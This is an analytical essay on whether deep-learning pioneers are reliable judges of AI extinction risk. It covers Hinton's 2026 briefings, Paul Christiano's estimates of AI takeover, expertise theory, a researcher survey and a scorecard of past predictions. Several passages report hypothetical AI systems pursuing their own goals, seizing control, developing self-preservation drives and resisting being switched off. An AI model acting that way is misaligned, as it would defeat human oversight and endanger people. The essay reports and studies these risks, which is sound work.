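Nine days after the veto, Hinton won the Nobel Prize. If governments had mainly been responding to his prestige, they should have paid more attention to extinction risk over the following months. But at the next major AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President J. D. Vance said he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. The election of a new government in Washington mattered more than any prestige Hinton gained from the prize.

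In Europe, Bengio had more effect by working on the details of regulation than through the extinction statement, which far more people heard about. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, long before he or Hinton warned of extinction, so their warnings can't explain why it exists. But the final version added duties for makers of general-purpose models, and Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code of practice explaining how companies can comply. The code, published in July 2025, includes loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess.

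Hinton went to Washington in September 2026 and briefed members of Congress behind closed doors. He also spoke to reporters at the Capitol on 16 September, as pictured in Boursorama's *A Dublin, les dirigeants de l'UE débattent pour la première fois*. Axios reported that President Trump had by then dismissed calls for new guardrails, saying the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president. Hinton was unlikely to persuade Trump, whom he has called a corrupt, senile felon. Some members of Congress may have been more receptive, but because the briefing was closed, outsiders can't tell whether anyone changed a position.

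### The Dublin meeting

The leaders of the EU's 27 countries met in Dublin on 13 November 2026 for their first summit discussion devoted to AI. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, invited two guests. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, spoke about competitiveness and Europe's dependence on foreign technology. Hinton spoke about safety and the effects on society. Loss of control was one of many subjects in his session, which also covered children's rights, elections, cyberattacks and the power of large companies, according to Infocom (2026).

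Hinton had brought a new warning. Two days earlier, he had said that he used to be the one who scared people, by telling them that AI might become smarter than humans within 10 years. Then he heard lectures in which Paul Christiano said it "might happen in the next 18 months", which terrified him. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) quotes him as saying he planned to tell "a bunch of government leaders that on Friday" and see how they reacted.

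Christiano is much less famous than Hinton but has worked more directly on the problem. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. He also founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI do what its developers intend, and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. Hinton introduced him in Toronto on 9 November at the first of three Hinton Lectures, run by a foundation Hinton helped start.

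Christiano told the audience that his most important sentence was that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that a president would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the American army. He thinks many people would probably die. He said that any number was subjective opinion, because he had no quantitative model and no similar past events to count. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) has the transcript. Other estimates come from Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), BetaKit's October interview, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, and BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation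 board member says* (2026), which covers the second lecture.

| Date in 2026 | Estimate | Event | Condition or period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 4% | Catastrophic loss of control | Within one year | Infobae |
| September | 15% | Catastrophic loss of control | Within three years | Infobae |
| October | "A real chance" | AI that people could hardly defeat if it turned against them | Within 6 to 18 months | BetaKit |
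| 9 November | "Something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | If developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | 80,000 Hours |
| 9 November | "Exceptionally high" | AI takeover | With realistic policy responses | 80,000 Hours |
| 10 November | "Material risk" | AI takeover | Within 6 to 18 months | BetaKit |

The coin flip and the 15 percent are compatible. The coin flip assumes that nobody slows down, which Christiano doesn't expect, and he attached no date to it. He had also become more worried since September. According to Infobae, he raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress will keep accelerating from about a half to about two thirds, based on data he has little confidence in. He raised it after AI, by his account, made more progress in mathematics during October than people had made in the previous decade.

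People who repeat the figures can easily drop the conditions. In his introduction to the lectures, the podcast host Rob Wiblin first says that the risk is perhaps as high as 50 percent if people take no significant extra precautions, but by the end of the sentence he is talking about driving it down "from 50%" without the condition. Christiano had said in October that AI might be capable of winning a fight against humanity in 6 to 18 months, and in November that there was some risk of a takeover in that time. Hinton was vaguer still and spoke of "this stuff" happening within 18 months. A prime minister who heard Hinton's version might think that a leading expert had predicted the date.

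Still, it was sensible of Hinton to pass on the warning, because he had access to the leaders and Christiano had studied the problem more closely. But the leaders could not question Christiano, and Hinton's fear did not confirm the estimate, because hearing the estimate had caused it. Christiano's expertise also makes him a better judge of how training can go wrong than of when machines might defeat an army, a kind of forecast nobody has been able to check.

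Important evidence is also unavailable to the public. Christiano said that three researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had spent weeks studying private data at Anthropic and reached a conclusion similar to his about the pace of progress, but could not publish their results. According to Infobae, Gizmodo also said that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, though it considered it cynical to stop at that explanation.

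The press gave Hinton much of the credit for the warning, another example of the Matthew effect. NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı. "İnsanlık kontrolünü 3 yılda kaybedebilir* (2026) presents the three-year estimate, then less than a week old, in its headline as a new warning from the "father of AI" and names Christiano only in the body of the article.

### What the leaders heard and decided

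It isn't clear whether Hinton delivered the message as he had planned. The Irish premier, Micheál Martin, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, described his talk to reporters afterwards, but neither mentions Christiano or a date in the long quotations in McCurry's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*. Martin said Hinton had stressed that he was "a scientist, not a policy expert", and had argued strongly for global regulation. Von der Leyen said he had set out the "enormous risks" of runaway AI and called on Europe to start building a system of global governance. She also mentioned his familiar comparison with the testing of medicines, so at least one of his proposals reached the person in Europe best placed to act on it.

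Von der Leyen had named the risk that AI might escape control before her meeting with Hinton began, according to Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen*, and in September 2023 she had quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, accuse the Commission of taking its ideas about superintelligence from American technology executives, who have a financial interest in them. More than 200 scientists and scholars signed a letter asking her to retract her claims. The scientists who endorse AI risk claims and the executives have given her much the same message about how powerful AI will become, so one can't tell from her speeches which group convinced her.

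Mensch told the leaders that Europe had the technology and talent to lead and now needed speed, money and close coordination. Mistral had refused to join Altman's and Amodei's calls to slow AI development. Boursorama's *IA* (2026) reports that Mistral regards these calls as an American tactic to protect a lead. After the meeting, President Emmanuel Macron also asked for more investment, faster decisions and joint action. Macron probably held this view before the meeting, since he already had good reasons to support Mistral, France's leading AI company.

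No one had expected major decisions in Dublin, according to Boursorama (2026). The Irish presidency's *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government* describes the informal format as one for open discussion and strategic reflection. Estonia and Finland called for a common EU system to respond to serious AI incidents. The leaders agreed to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen in Belgium, and will make its effects on society the main theme of a social policy summit later that year, The Brussels Times reports. Costa said the EU could use its experience with the AI Act to help shape international standards.

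Von der Leyen promised a proposal on financing Europe's "technological sovereignty" before the end of November, and estimated that this sovereignty would require at least €500 billion in investment. Mensch's subject led to a specific proposal within weeks, while Hinton's led to more discussion. This may be weak evidence of which guest was more persuasive, because European leaders can offer money to European companies without anyone else's consent, but the global rules Hinton wants would need the agreement of the United States and China.

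## Does skill in building neural networks make someone an expert on AI risk?

Less than two weeks after the extinction statement appeared, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the world to take it seriously. He said that alarm bells over AI were loudest from the developers who designed it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object that he made a disputed forecast sound like the uniform view of experts. He also assumed that the people who design AI are the right people to judge its dangers.

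The claim that AI poses an extinction risk combines several claims. Machine learning scientists are the right people to judge some of these, but their careers prepare them much less well to judge others.

### What the extinction claim involves

For AI to escape human control and cause extinction, engineers have to build systems capable of doing so, and at least one of those systems has to pursue goals its makers did not intend. People have to miss the problem or fail to correct it in time, and companies or governments have to use the system despite the danger.

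Machine learning researchers know most about how capable AI systems might become. Someone who has trained networks for decades has seen which tasks once looked impossible, what made them possible, and which failures persist as networks grow. Hinton's argument that copies of a network can pool what they learn comes directly from such knowledge.

AI researchers know less about when advanced AI will arrive. The pace of AI also depends on how much investors spend and how many chips factories can make, which are questions for economists. When researchers do give dates, their answers are unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between surveys in 2022 and 2023. Researchers in the 2023 survey put the full automation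 of labour in 2116. Companies would need time to adopt such machines, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 69-year gap.

Whether training can give a system the intended goals is also partly a machine learning question. Ng worked on a version of it as a doctoral student. In 2000 he and Stuart Russell published a paper on inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a program watches someone act and works out what reward would explain her behaviour. They pointed out that many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, because no other action would have earned her more. By the same reasoning, an AI system that has behaved well so far may have the goal its makers wanted, or another goal that has produced the same actions.

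Most machine learning researchers spend their time raising a system's score on some measure of performance. It takes a different skill to ask whether the system is pursuing the score itself or what the score is meant to measure, and safety researchers practise that skill more.

Noticing and correcting AI failures also takes knowledge from outside machine learning. People who train networks know how hard it is to tell from the weights what a network will do. But computer security specialists have more experience with opponents who search for a single weakness, and nuclear engineers have more experience preventing rare disasters. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Analysts start with a disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and work back to the equipment failures and human errors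 that could combine to cause it. They then estimate the probability of each and use these estimates to calculate the probability of the disaster.

Risk analysis works for a nuclear reactor because engineers can list most of the ways it might fail. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose AI system, which may also fail in ways that hide the error. Methods from computer security have a different problem, because their designers assumed human attackers, whose abilities change fairly slowly. So a nuclear engineer knows how to do the analysis but not which AI failures to include, and an AI researcher often has the opposite problem.

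How companies and governments will behave is mainly a question for economists and political scientists. Suppose two companies would both like to test their next models for another year, but each expects to lose its customers if the other releases first. Both may then release early, though neither wanted to. Economists study when such races happen and which rules prevent them, and political scientists have studied similar races between nuclear powers. People don't learn about this by training neural networks, although Hinton, LeCun and Ng have watched large companies make such decisions from the inside.

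Fisher and Severini add that beliefs can drive a race, because companies and states that think very powerful AI is inevitable have a strong reason to get it first. A famous scientist who announces that such AI is coming soon may therefore speed up the race he is warning about.

To estimate the overall risk, someone has to combine the steps. If p₁ is the probability that engineers build sufficiently capable systems, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the probabilities of unintended goals, failed correction and reckless use, each given that the earlier steps have happened, then the total is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄. A reader who gives each step 50 percent gets a total of about 6 percent. Raising each step to 70 percent makes the total 24 percent, nearly four times as high.

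Suppose this reader starts at 50 percent for each of the four steps, for a total of 6.25 percent. If she trusts Hinton completely on capability and he convinces her that the first step is certain, her total doubles to 12.5 percent. She still needs estimates for the other three steps, and Hinton's expertise helps less with those.

The formula covers only one route to disaster. Other routes, such as deliberate misuse, add to the total risk. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and review five research traditions that bear on AI risk, including safety engineering and cybersecurity. They think none is sufficient alone.

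Specialists in AI risk have studied more of these steps than most people, but that doesn't make them good at estimating how likely each step is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports the judgements of 272 such specialists, warns that they have no track record of accurate forecasts and often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting world events. The study used specialists anyway because general forecasters don't know enough to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. Superforecasters' records also come from questions whose answers people could later check, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to learn from it.

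### Epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) defines an expert as someone with enough evidence to answer a field's questions and enough skill to evaluate that evidence. An expert who judges another field's questions without both is trespassing.

Trespassing is easy to spot when an astrophysicist dismisses philosophy, but much harder when a question belongs to several fields at once. Ballantyne calls such questions hybridized. One of his examples is what caused the dinosaurs' extinction, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. Whether AI will cause human extinction is also a hybridized question. An economist who dismisses it without understanding neural networks is trespassing, and so is a computer scientist who answers it without understanding arms races.

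Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Ng all go beyond their expertise when they give a confident answer to the whole question of AI risk. People usually criticize Hinton and Bengio for this, because they are raising the alarm, but LeCun and Ng also need to be right about how companies, governments and future machines will behave to be sure that no catastrophe is coming.

Ballantyne thinks that people who realise they are trespassing, or judging questions outside their expertise, should usually become less confident. Trespassing concerns how they reached a belief, so it isn't direct evidence that the belief is false. A critic who shows that Hinton knows little about treaties gives people a reason to discount his views on them, but hasn't shown that treaties will work. Ballantyne's advice also matters more for firm opinions than for tentative ones. Hinton has called his 10 to 20 percent risk estimate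 a wild guess, so he has less reason to lower his confidence than someone who is certain either way. A very low estimate isn't necessarily overconfident, though, because only one of the steps leading to catastrophe has to fail for a sceptic to be right.

A scientist who trespasses on another field may defend himself by claiming that his skills carry over. On AI risk, this is a more likely defense than arguing that the other field has nothing relevant to offer or that his own evidence already settles the question, neither of which is plausible. Psychologists have studied when skills carry over. In a 1941 experiment in Cincinnati, boys shot at an underwater target. Some had first learned how water bends light, which makes an object appear to be where it isn't. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, these boys needed fewer shots to hit it than boys who hadn't learned about refraction.

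Their knowledge helped because both tasks had the same underlying structure. Ballantyne's review of the research suggests that skills transfer less well the more two situations differ, and that people often don't notice when their skills haven't transferred. If a classical pianist claims that he can also play jazz, his listeners should ask to hear some. Ballantyne likewise wants to see a track record in the new field.

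By this standard, the scientists' skill at training networks probably carries over well to studying how training shapes goals, but it carries over much less well to predicting what China will do if the United States slows down. Nobody, including these four, has a track record of predicting extinction.

Ballantyne allows scientists to discuss questions outside their field, because investigating a question is different from being sure of the answer. They can also make conditional claims about what follows if another field establishes something. Bengio's 2023 essay on rogue AI takes roughly this form, since it starts from hypotheses and works out their consequences. Scientists can also collaborate across fields, and Ballantyne suggests that perhaps "we should never trespass alone."

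Bengio has followed this advice most thoroughly, by leading the international report, which had many contributors and reviewers. In 2024 he and Hinton also published an article on extreme AI risks in *Science* with co-authors from other fields, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and economics. LeCun wrote his 2019 article against fear of AI with a neuroscientist, who knew more than he did about why animals seek dominance. But collaboration protects a scientist from error only if his colleagues might tell him he is wrong, so the report's sceptical advisers are a better safeguard than co-authors who already agree.

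Ng's comparison of killer robots to overpopulation on Mars is mainly a claim about timing. Timing is closer to his field than politics is, but AI researchers' answers have been least stable on questions about timing.

### Types of expertise

Ballantyne treats expertise as a threshold that someone either meets or doesn't, while the sociologists Collins and Evans distinguish different kinds. People with contributory expertise can do a field's work, while people with interactional expertise can understand practitioners and discuss the work with them but can't do it themselves. Collins acquired interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics by spending years among physicists.

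In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) divide referred expertise, or expertise brought from another field, into two kinds. In the technical kind, a scientist applies what she knows to a new subject, as when a particle physicist works on gravitational waves. They think this succeeds only if she first learns enough to talk with specialists in the new subject. The other kind, referred discrimination, is skill at judging people. A manager who has worked with many scientists knows that people often claim that their favourite idea is simple and ready to use, and that everyone else's ideas will fail. She can use this experience in a field whose technical details she doesn't understand.

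All four scientists have contributory expertise in machine learning, but their expertise in safety research varies more. Bengio now does safety research at LawZero, so he has the best claim to contributory expertise in that field. Hinton mostly explains and endorses other people's work, which takes interactional expertise. LeCun has argued about these ideas in public for years and knows the vocabulary, though people who disagree with him may doubt that he has understood the arguments. Ng's early work with Russell contributed directly to research on specifying goals, but he has since spent most of his career applying and teaching machine learning.

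The four rank differently on their knowledge of companies. Hinton, LeCun and Ng have all worked for large technology firms and can probably tell when the head of a laboratory is exaggerating. Bengio has spent most of his career at a university and has had less practice. Knowing how certain people behave is useful, but it isn't a theory of competition, and none of the four is an economist or a political scientist.

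Reviewers of Collins and Evans's earlier work have questioned how well these categories apply. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* objects that a physicist from another field would judge a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who had only learned to talk about them, because the physicist has handled instruments and data. If that is right, LeCun and Ng may judge some safety research better than a commentator who has read far more of it. A review in American Scientist argues that the scheme makes sense when one specialty is clearly relevant to a problem but works less well when many compete. Many fields are relevant to human extinction.

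Someone also has to decide which fields are relevant, and experts can get this wrong. Fallout from Chernobyl contaminated sheep pastures in Cumbria, in northern England. Scientists treated the problem as one of isotopes, soil and vegetation and overlooked the farmers, who knew how sheep farming worked on those hills. If AI researchers alone define the problem of AI risk, they may overlook people who know how a company or a defence ministry makes decisions.

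Collins and colleagues also separate technical questions from political ones about priorities, on which every citizen has a say. The extinction statement involves both, since it claims that AI could cause extinction, which is a technical question, though a very broad one, and that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The second claim depends partly on what else people want governments to do, and a Turing Award winner's preference about that counts no more than anyone else's.

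### The forum essay on the pioneers

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* examines how much weight Hinton, Bengio and LeCun deserve on AI risk. It argues that their 30 to 40 years each in deep learning entitle them to as much trust as any other expert in the field, but that people who build the newest models know more about those models. It counts only one big paper by the three in the previous five years, Hinton's work on SimCLR, a way to train image networks without labels.

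These scientists may deserve extra weight because they persisted with neural networks when most AI researchers preferred programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. The author therefore trusts them more than prominent researchers whose approaches have achieved less. Those researchers include Judea Pearl, who is known for Bayesian networks and worries about AI risk, and Melanie Mitchell, who worked on genetic algorithms and was LeCun's partner in the 2023 debate.

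Pearl's case shows a problem with using skill in building neural networks to judge expertise on AI risk. His approach uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show how the probability of each event depends on others. This approach may have been less successful for building capable AI, but it is a better tool than backpropagation for working out how likely a chain of events is. Jackson and colleagues compare two leading proposals for estimating AI risk, one of which uses Bayesian networks.

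The author also sees reason to trust the pioneers less, because they may have been right partly by luck. They chose neural networks for their resemblance to the brain, but the author thinks the networks probably work because describing each input with a very large number of values lets them form rich representations. A commenter objected that the brain's abilities were a good reason to imitate it, and that those abilities might come from the same kind of representation. The author replied that the pioneers had not worked this out from first principles, and that Hinton was still looking for a more brain-like method in 2022.

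A scientist can have a sound instinct without a correct theory of why it works. But forecasts of AI depend on predicting when a method will stop succeeding, which is harder for someone who doesn't know why it succeeded.

The pioneers also failed to foresee how quickly AI would improve in the few years before the essay. Almost everyone else failed too, so the author thinks this lowers their authority without raising anyone else's. The author still ranks the three above most other sources, but gives any one expert less weight on AI risk than on most other problems.

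This is a reasonable conclusion about what neural networks might become able to do, because the pioneers have a record on that question. The essay gives no reason to trust them over a political scientist on whether states will cooperate. It also doesn't discuss Ng. By its standards he would count as an expert in deep learning but get less credit for persistence, because he turned to neural networks later.

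### What AI experts know about safety research

If building AI taught people about its risks, most AI researchers would know the main ideas in safety research. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this with a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 111 who responded, about two thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

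Field asked respondents how familiar they were with several terms, including "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the idea behind Hinton's power-seeking robots. The idea is that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals. Only 21 percent knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it at all.) People interested in safety were probably more likely to answer the survey, so familiarity among AI researchers in general may be lower.

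He also asked people how far they agreed with statements about AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
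| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that the risks are overstated and that people can always switch a system off. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected it to try to preserve itself and wanted researchers to take catastrophe seriously.

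Of the respondents, 77 percent (78 percent in the abstract) agreed that researchers should be concerned, and 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Those respondents may have meant only that a responsible engineer ought to consider what could go wrong, so the 77 percent may be weaker support for Hinton and Bengio than it appears.

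Respondents who knew more about safety research were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it.

His evidence for this is weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that risks are overstated was −0.23, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squared, that means familiarity accounts for roughly 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. Reading about safety may make people worry, but the correlation could also arise because people who already worry have more reason to read about it. The roughly ten safety researchers in the sample were both familiar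 with the ideas and very worried, so even this small group may have produced part of the correlation.

Field also tested whether reading warnings about AI makes people more worried. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages, including a warning by Russell and a news article that didn't mention extinction. The warnings didn't clearly change opinions compared with the article. But only 87 people reached the experiment, and few people change their view of the future in five minutes, so the result doesn't rule out an effect.

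Someone can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, though most of them didn't know the term "instrumental convergence". Ignorance of the idea can't explain LeCun's scepticism, because he has publicly disputed it for years.

The survey shows that many people succeed in machine learning without knowing safety research. The safety researchers, in turn, were less familiar with some of the harder concepts in machine learning. Each group therefore risks making judgments about the other's field without the necessary expertise.

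### Does knowing how AI works show where it will lead?

Some people who doubt Hinton and Bengio argue from history that inventors are bad at predicting the long-term course of their own inventions. Fisher and Severini instead argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society are mostly disagreeing about history and philosophy, so technical knowledge can't settle the matter. They cite Hinton himself, who attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament.

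According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who predicts such a transformation has to take a position on whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead people can sensibly forecast technology, and whether progress will keep accelerating. The last question is hard because growth that will continue looks much like growth that is about to level off. In the early 1900s, the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal production and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Fisher and Severini want historians, philosophers and political theorists to join the debate because engineers have no special training in such questions.

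The best reply is that evidence bears on some of these questions. Fisher and Severini describe three possible futures, in which obstacles to innovation grow faster than innovation, at the same rate, or more slowly. These correspond closely to values of r below, equal to and above 1 in the 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, who cite estimates of r from data. Fisher and Severini point to research suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Progress can still speed up if the amount of research grows fast enough to compensate, as it might if AI systems did the work. The estimates are uncertain, but better data could improve them, whereas data would not help with a purely philosophical disagreement.

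This reply doesn't restore the inventors' authority, because measuring r is closer to economics than to computer science. People who study long-term trends might not do better either. In the early 2000s, Theodore Modis, a critic of predictions of endless exponential growth, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use and expected it to stop at about 72 percent of people. In the United States it is now around 92 percent.

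Fisher and Severini's criticism is most damaging to people who say that transformative AI is inevitable. Fisher and Severini accept that weaker versions of the prediction are "not impossible", and they leave aside whether the effects would be good or bad. Their criticism is less damaging to Hinton and Bengio, who claim only that there is a serious chance of disaster, because being unable to predict the future does not make disaster unlikely.

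## How reliable have eminent scientists been outside the work that made them famous?

Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Ng have no track record of predicting human extinction, but they have made other predictions about AI, and some of those predictions can now be checked.

### Predictions by the four scientists

Selective quotation could make any of the four scientists look foolish or wise. To avoid this, the table includes a prediction, regardless of how it turned out, if the scientist made it in public, it concerns what AI will do or how it will develop, and a reader could tell what would prove it wrong. This rule excludes Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent, which is consistent with either outcome, and Bengio's 2015 remark that fear of AI was out of proportion, which no event could settle.

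| Who | Date | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, Bengio and LeCun | 1970s and 1980s | Neural networks will prove a better route to AI than hand-written rules | Borne out |
| Ng | September 2014 | Half of search queries will use speech or images within five years | Probably failed |
| Ng | February 2015 | Dangerous AI is perhaps hundreds or thousands of years away | Open |
| Ng | February 2015 | Human-level AI needs significantly different algorithms | Open |
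| Hinton | 2016 | Deep learning will outdo radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Failed |
| LeCun | January 2022 | Filling in missing data is the best available way to train intelligent systems | Borne out for language |
| LeCun | January 2022 | No model trained on text will learn that an object on a table moves with the table | Failed |
| Hinton | May 2023 | Chatbots will get better at reasoning quite fast | Borne out |
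| Hinton | May 2023 | Human-level AI will take 5 to 20 years | Open |
| Bengio | August 2023 | Human-level AI will take 5 to 20 years (90 percent confidence) | Open |
| LeCun | May 2024 | Language models cannot reason or plan | Failed in mathematics and software, open elsewhere |
| LeCun | May 2024 | Language models will never reach human-level intelligence | Open and disputed |
| Hinton | November 2026 | AI will cause a massive power cut or a week-long financial shutdown by the end of 2027 | Open |

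Counting each man's failures and comparing the totals would be misleading, because nobody has collected everything the four have said, and journalists remember a spectacular mistake better than a modest success.

Hinton's bet on neural networks is the most impressive of these predictions because he stuck to it when the industry had largely abandoned the approach, as Lazarus recalls in The Spectator. AlexNet came 40 years after he began his graduate work, so the bet is better evidence that he can recognise a promising method than that he can predict when it will work. Reporters don't interview the researchers of his generation who were just as stubborn about ideas that never worked.

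### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though The New Republic quotes him adding that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, remembers that Bengio was on stage with Hinton and that nobody objected. Gans himself found the argument compelling.

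Gans now separates Hinton's prediction that AI would read scans better than people, which was within his expertise, from his advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on much that was outside it. The advice was bad. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active American radiologists has grown by about 10 percent since Hinton gave it, and that their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55 percent, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Case loads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made scans cheaper and faster to produce. Diagnosis also takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, and the rest is spent on work such as supervising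 examinations and advising other doctors.

The number of radiology jobs is a poor test of the prediction, because America's public health insurance programmes pay for a scan only if a doctor does the final reading. Radiologists might have kept their jobs even if AI had become better at reading scans. A better test is *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), which compared radiologists, trainees and five leading AI models on 50 difficult cases. The radiologists were right 83 percent of the time, the trainees 45 percent, and GPT-5, the best model, 30 percent. These were general chatbots, and newer ones may do better. Programs built for one task, such as finding nodules in a chest scan, have done well, but a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work.

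Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he admitted that he had expected change too quickly, but he thinks he was right about the direction, because AI is making radiologists more efficient and accurate. His prediction fails even when limited to image analysis, which is what *Radiology's Last Exam* tests. Some people had trusted an expert on neural networks about the future of a medical profession. A doctor writing in The New Republic knows at least a few who chose other careers because of such predictions.

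### LeCun on language models

LeCun judged the method behind today's chatbots correctly. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, he called self-supervised learning "our best shot" at building intelligent systems. In this method, programmers hide part of the data, such as a word in a sentence, and train the network to fill it in. He argued that the network gets more information from each example this way. A label for one of 1,000 kinds of image carries just under 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), while the hidden part of a video carries far more. Ten months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose underlying model had learned mostly by predicting the next word. LeCun was cautious about how far the method would go, saying it might lead to human-level intelligence or only to a cat's.

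LeCun was less careful in another part of the conversation. If someone pushes a table, an object on top of it moves too. He believed that no text explained this, so even a vastly more powerful model trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering questions about what happens to the object. LeCun's example might have been in their training data by then, but they could also answer versions with other objects.

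In May 2024 LeCun told the Financial Times that language models lack persistent memory, do not understand the physical world, and "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term". PYMNTS's *Meta AI Head* reports that he also said they cannot plan hierarchically, which means breaking a large goal into smaller ones. Some evidence still supported him a year later. An article in Communications of the ACM described Apple research in which models built for reasoning failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of discs between three pegs. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs.

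But in July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It is hard to define reasoning sensibly in a way that excludes this. The claim about planning also looks wrong, at least for work on a computer, where AI agents now divide long programming jobs into steps. LeCun was more accurate about memory, because chatbots don't normally learn from their conversations, although companies have given them stored notes to consult.

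LeCun's 2024 claim about reasoning had no exception for mathematics or software development. But in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that outside those two fields, current AI only reproduces accumulated human knowledge, according to the South Korean outlet iNews24 (2026).

Hinton did better on the same question. In May 2023 he said that GPT-4 could already do simple reasoning, though not as well as a person, and that he expected it to improve "quite fast" (Fortune, 2023). This is the most direct comparison available between the two men, and both are experts on the subject.

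None of this refutes LeCun's broader view that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, because skill at mathematics is only part of intelligence. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him saying that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. Companies now also train models on images and sound, and reward them for completing tasks. If one of these models reached human level, LeCun could reply that text alone had not been enough. This makes his broader view much harder to test than his claims about reasoning and tables.

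### Dates for human-level AI

Ng explained his comparison with Mars most fully in a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said overpopulation on Mars might be a pressing problem in a few hundred years, but working on it now isn't productive. He also said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, though he didn't know. He gave the same range for general intelligence in Stanford News' *Stanford’s Robot Makers*, and told Fortune (2015) that computers that think like humans were much further off than some people believed.

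Nobody can yet refute a forecast of several centuries, but few forecasters would now make it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed a panel of AI experts for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If they do, the median forecast for the date of that agreement is 2050, even though the survey's definition requires AI to outperform most top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

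Ng's practical conclusion has held up less well than his dates. In 2017 Paul Christiano and his colleagues published work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly as safety research, and companies later used the method to make chatbots follow instructions. Work on keeping AI under control had thus become productive within three years of the interview.

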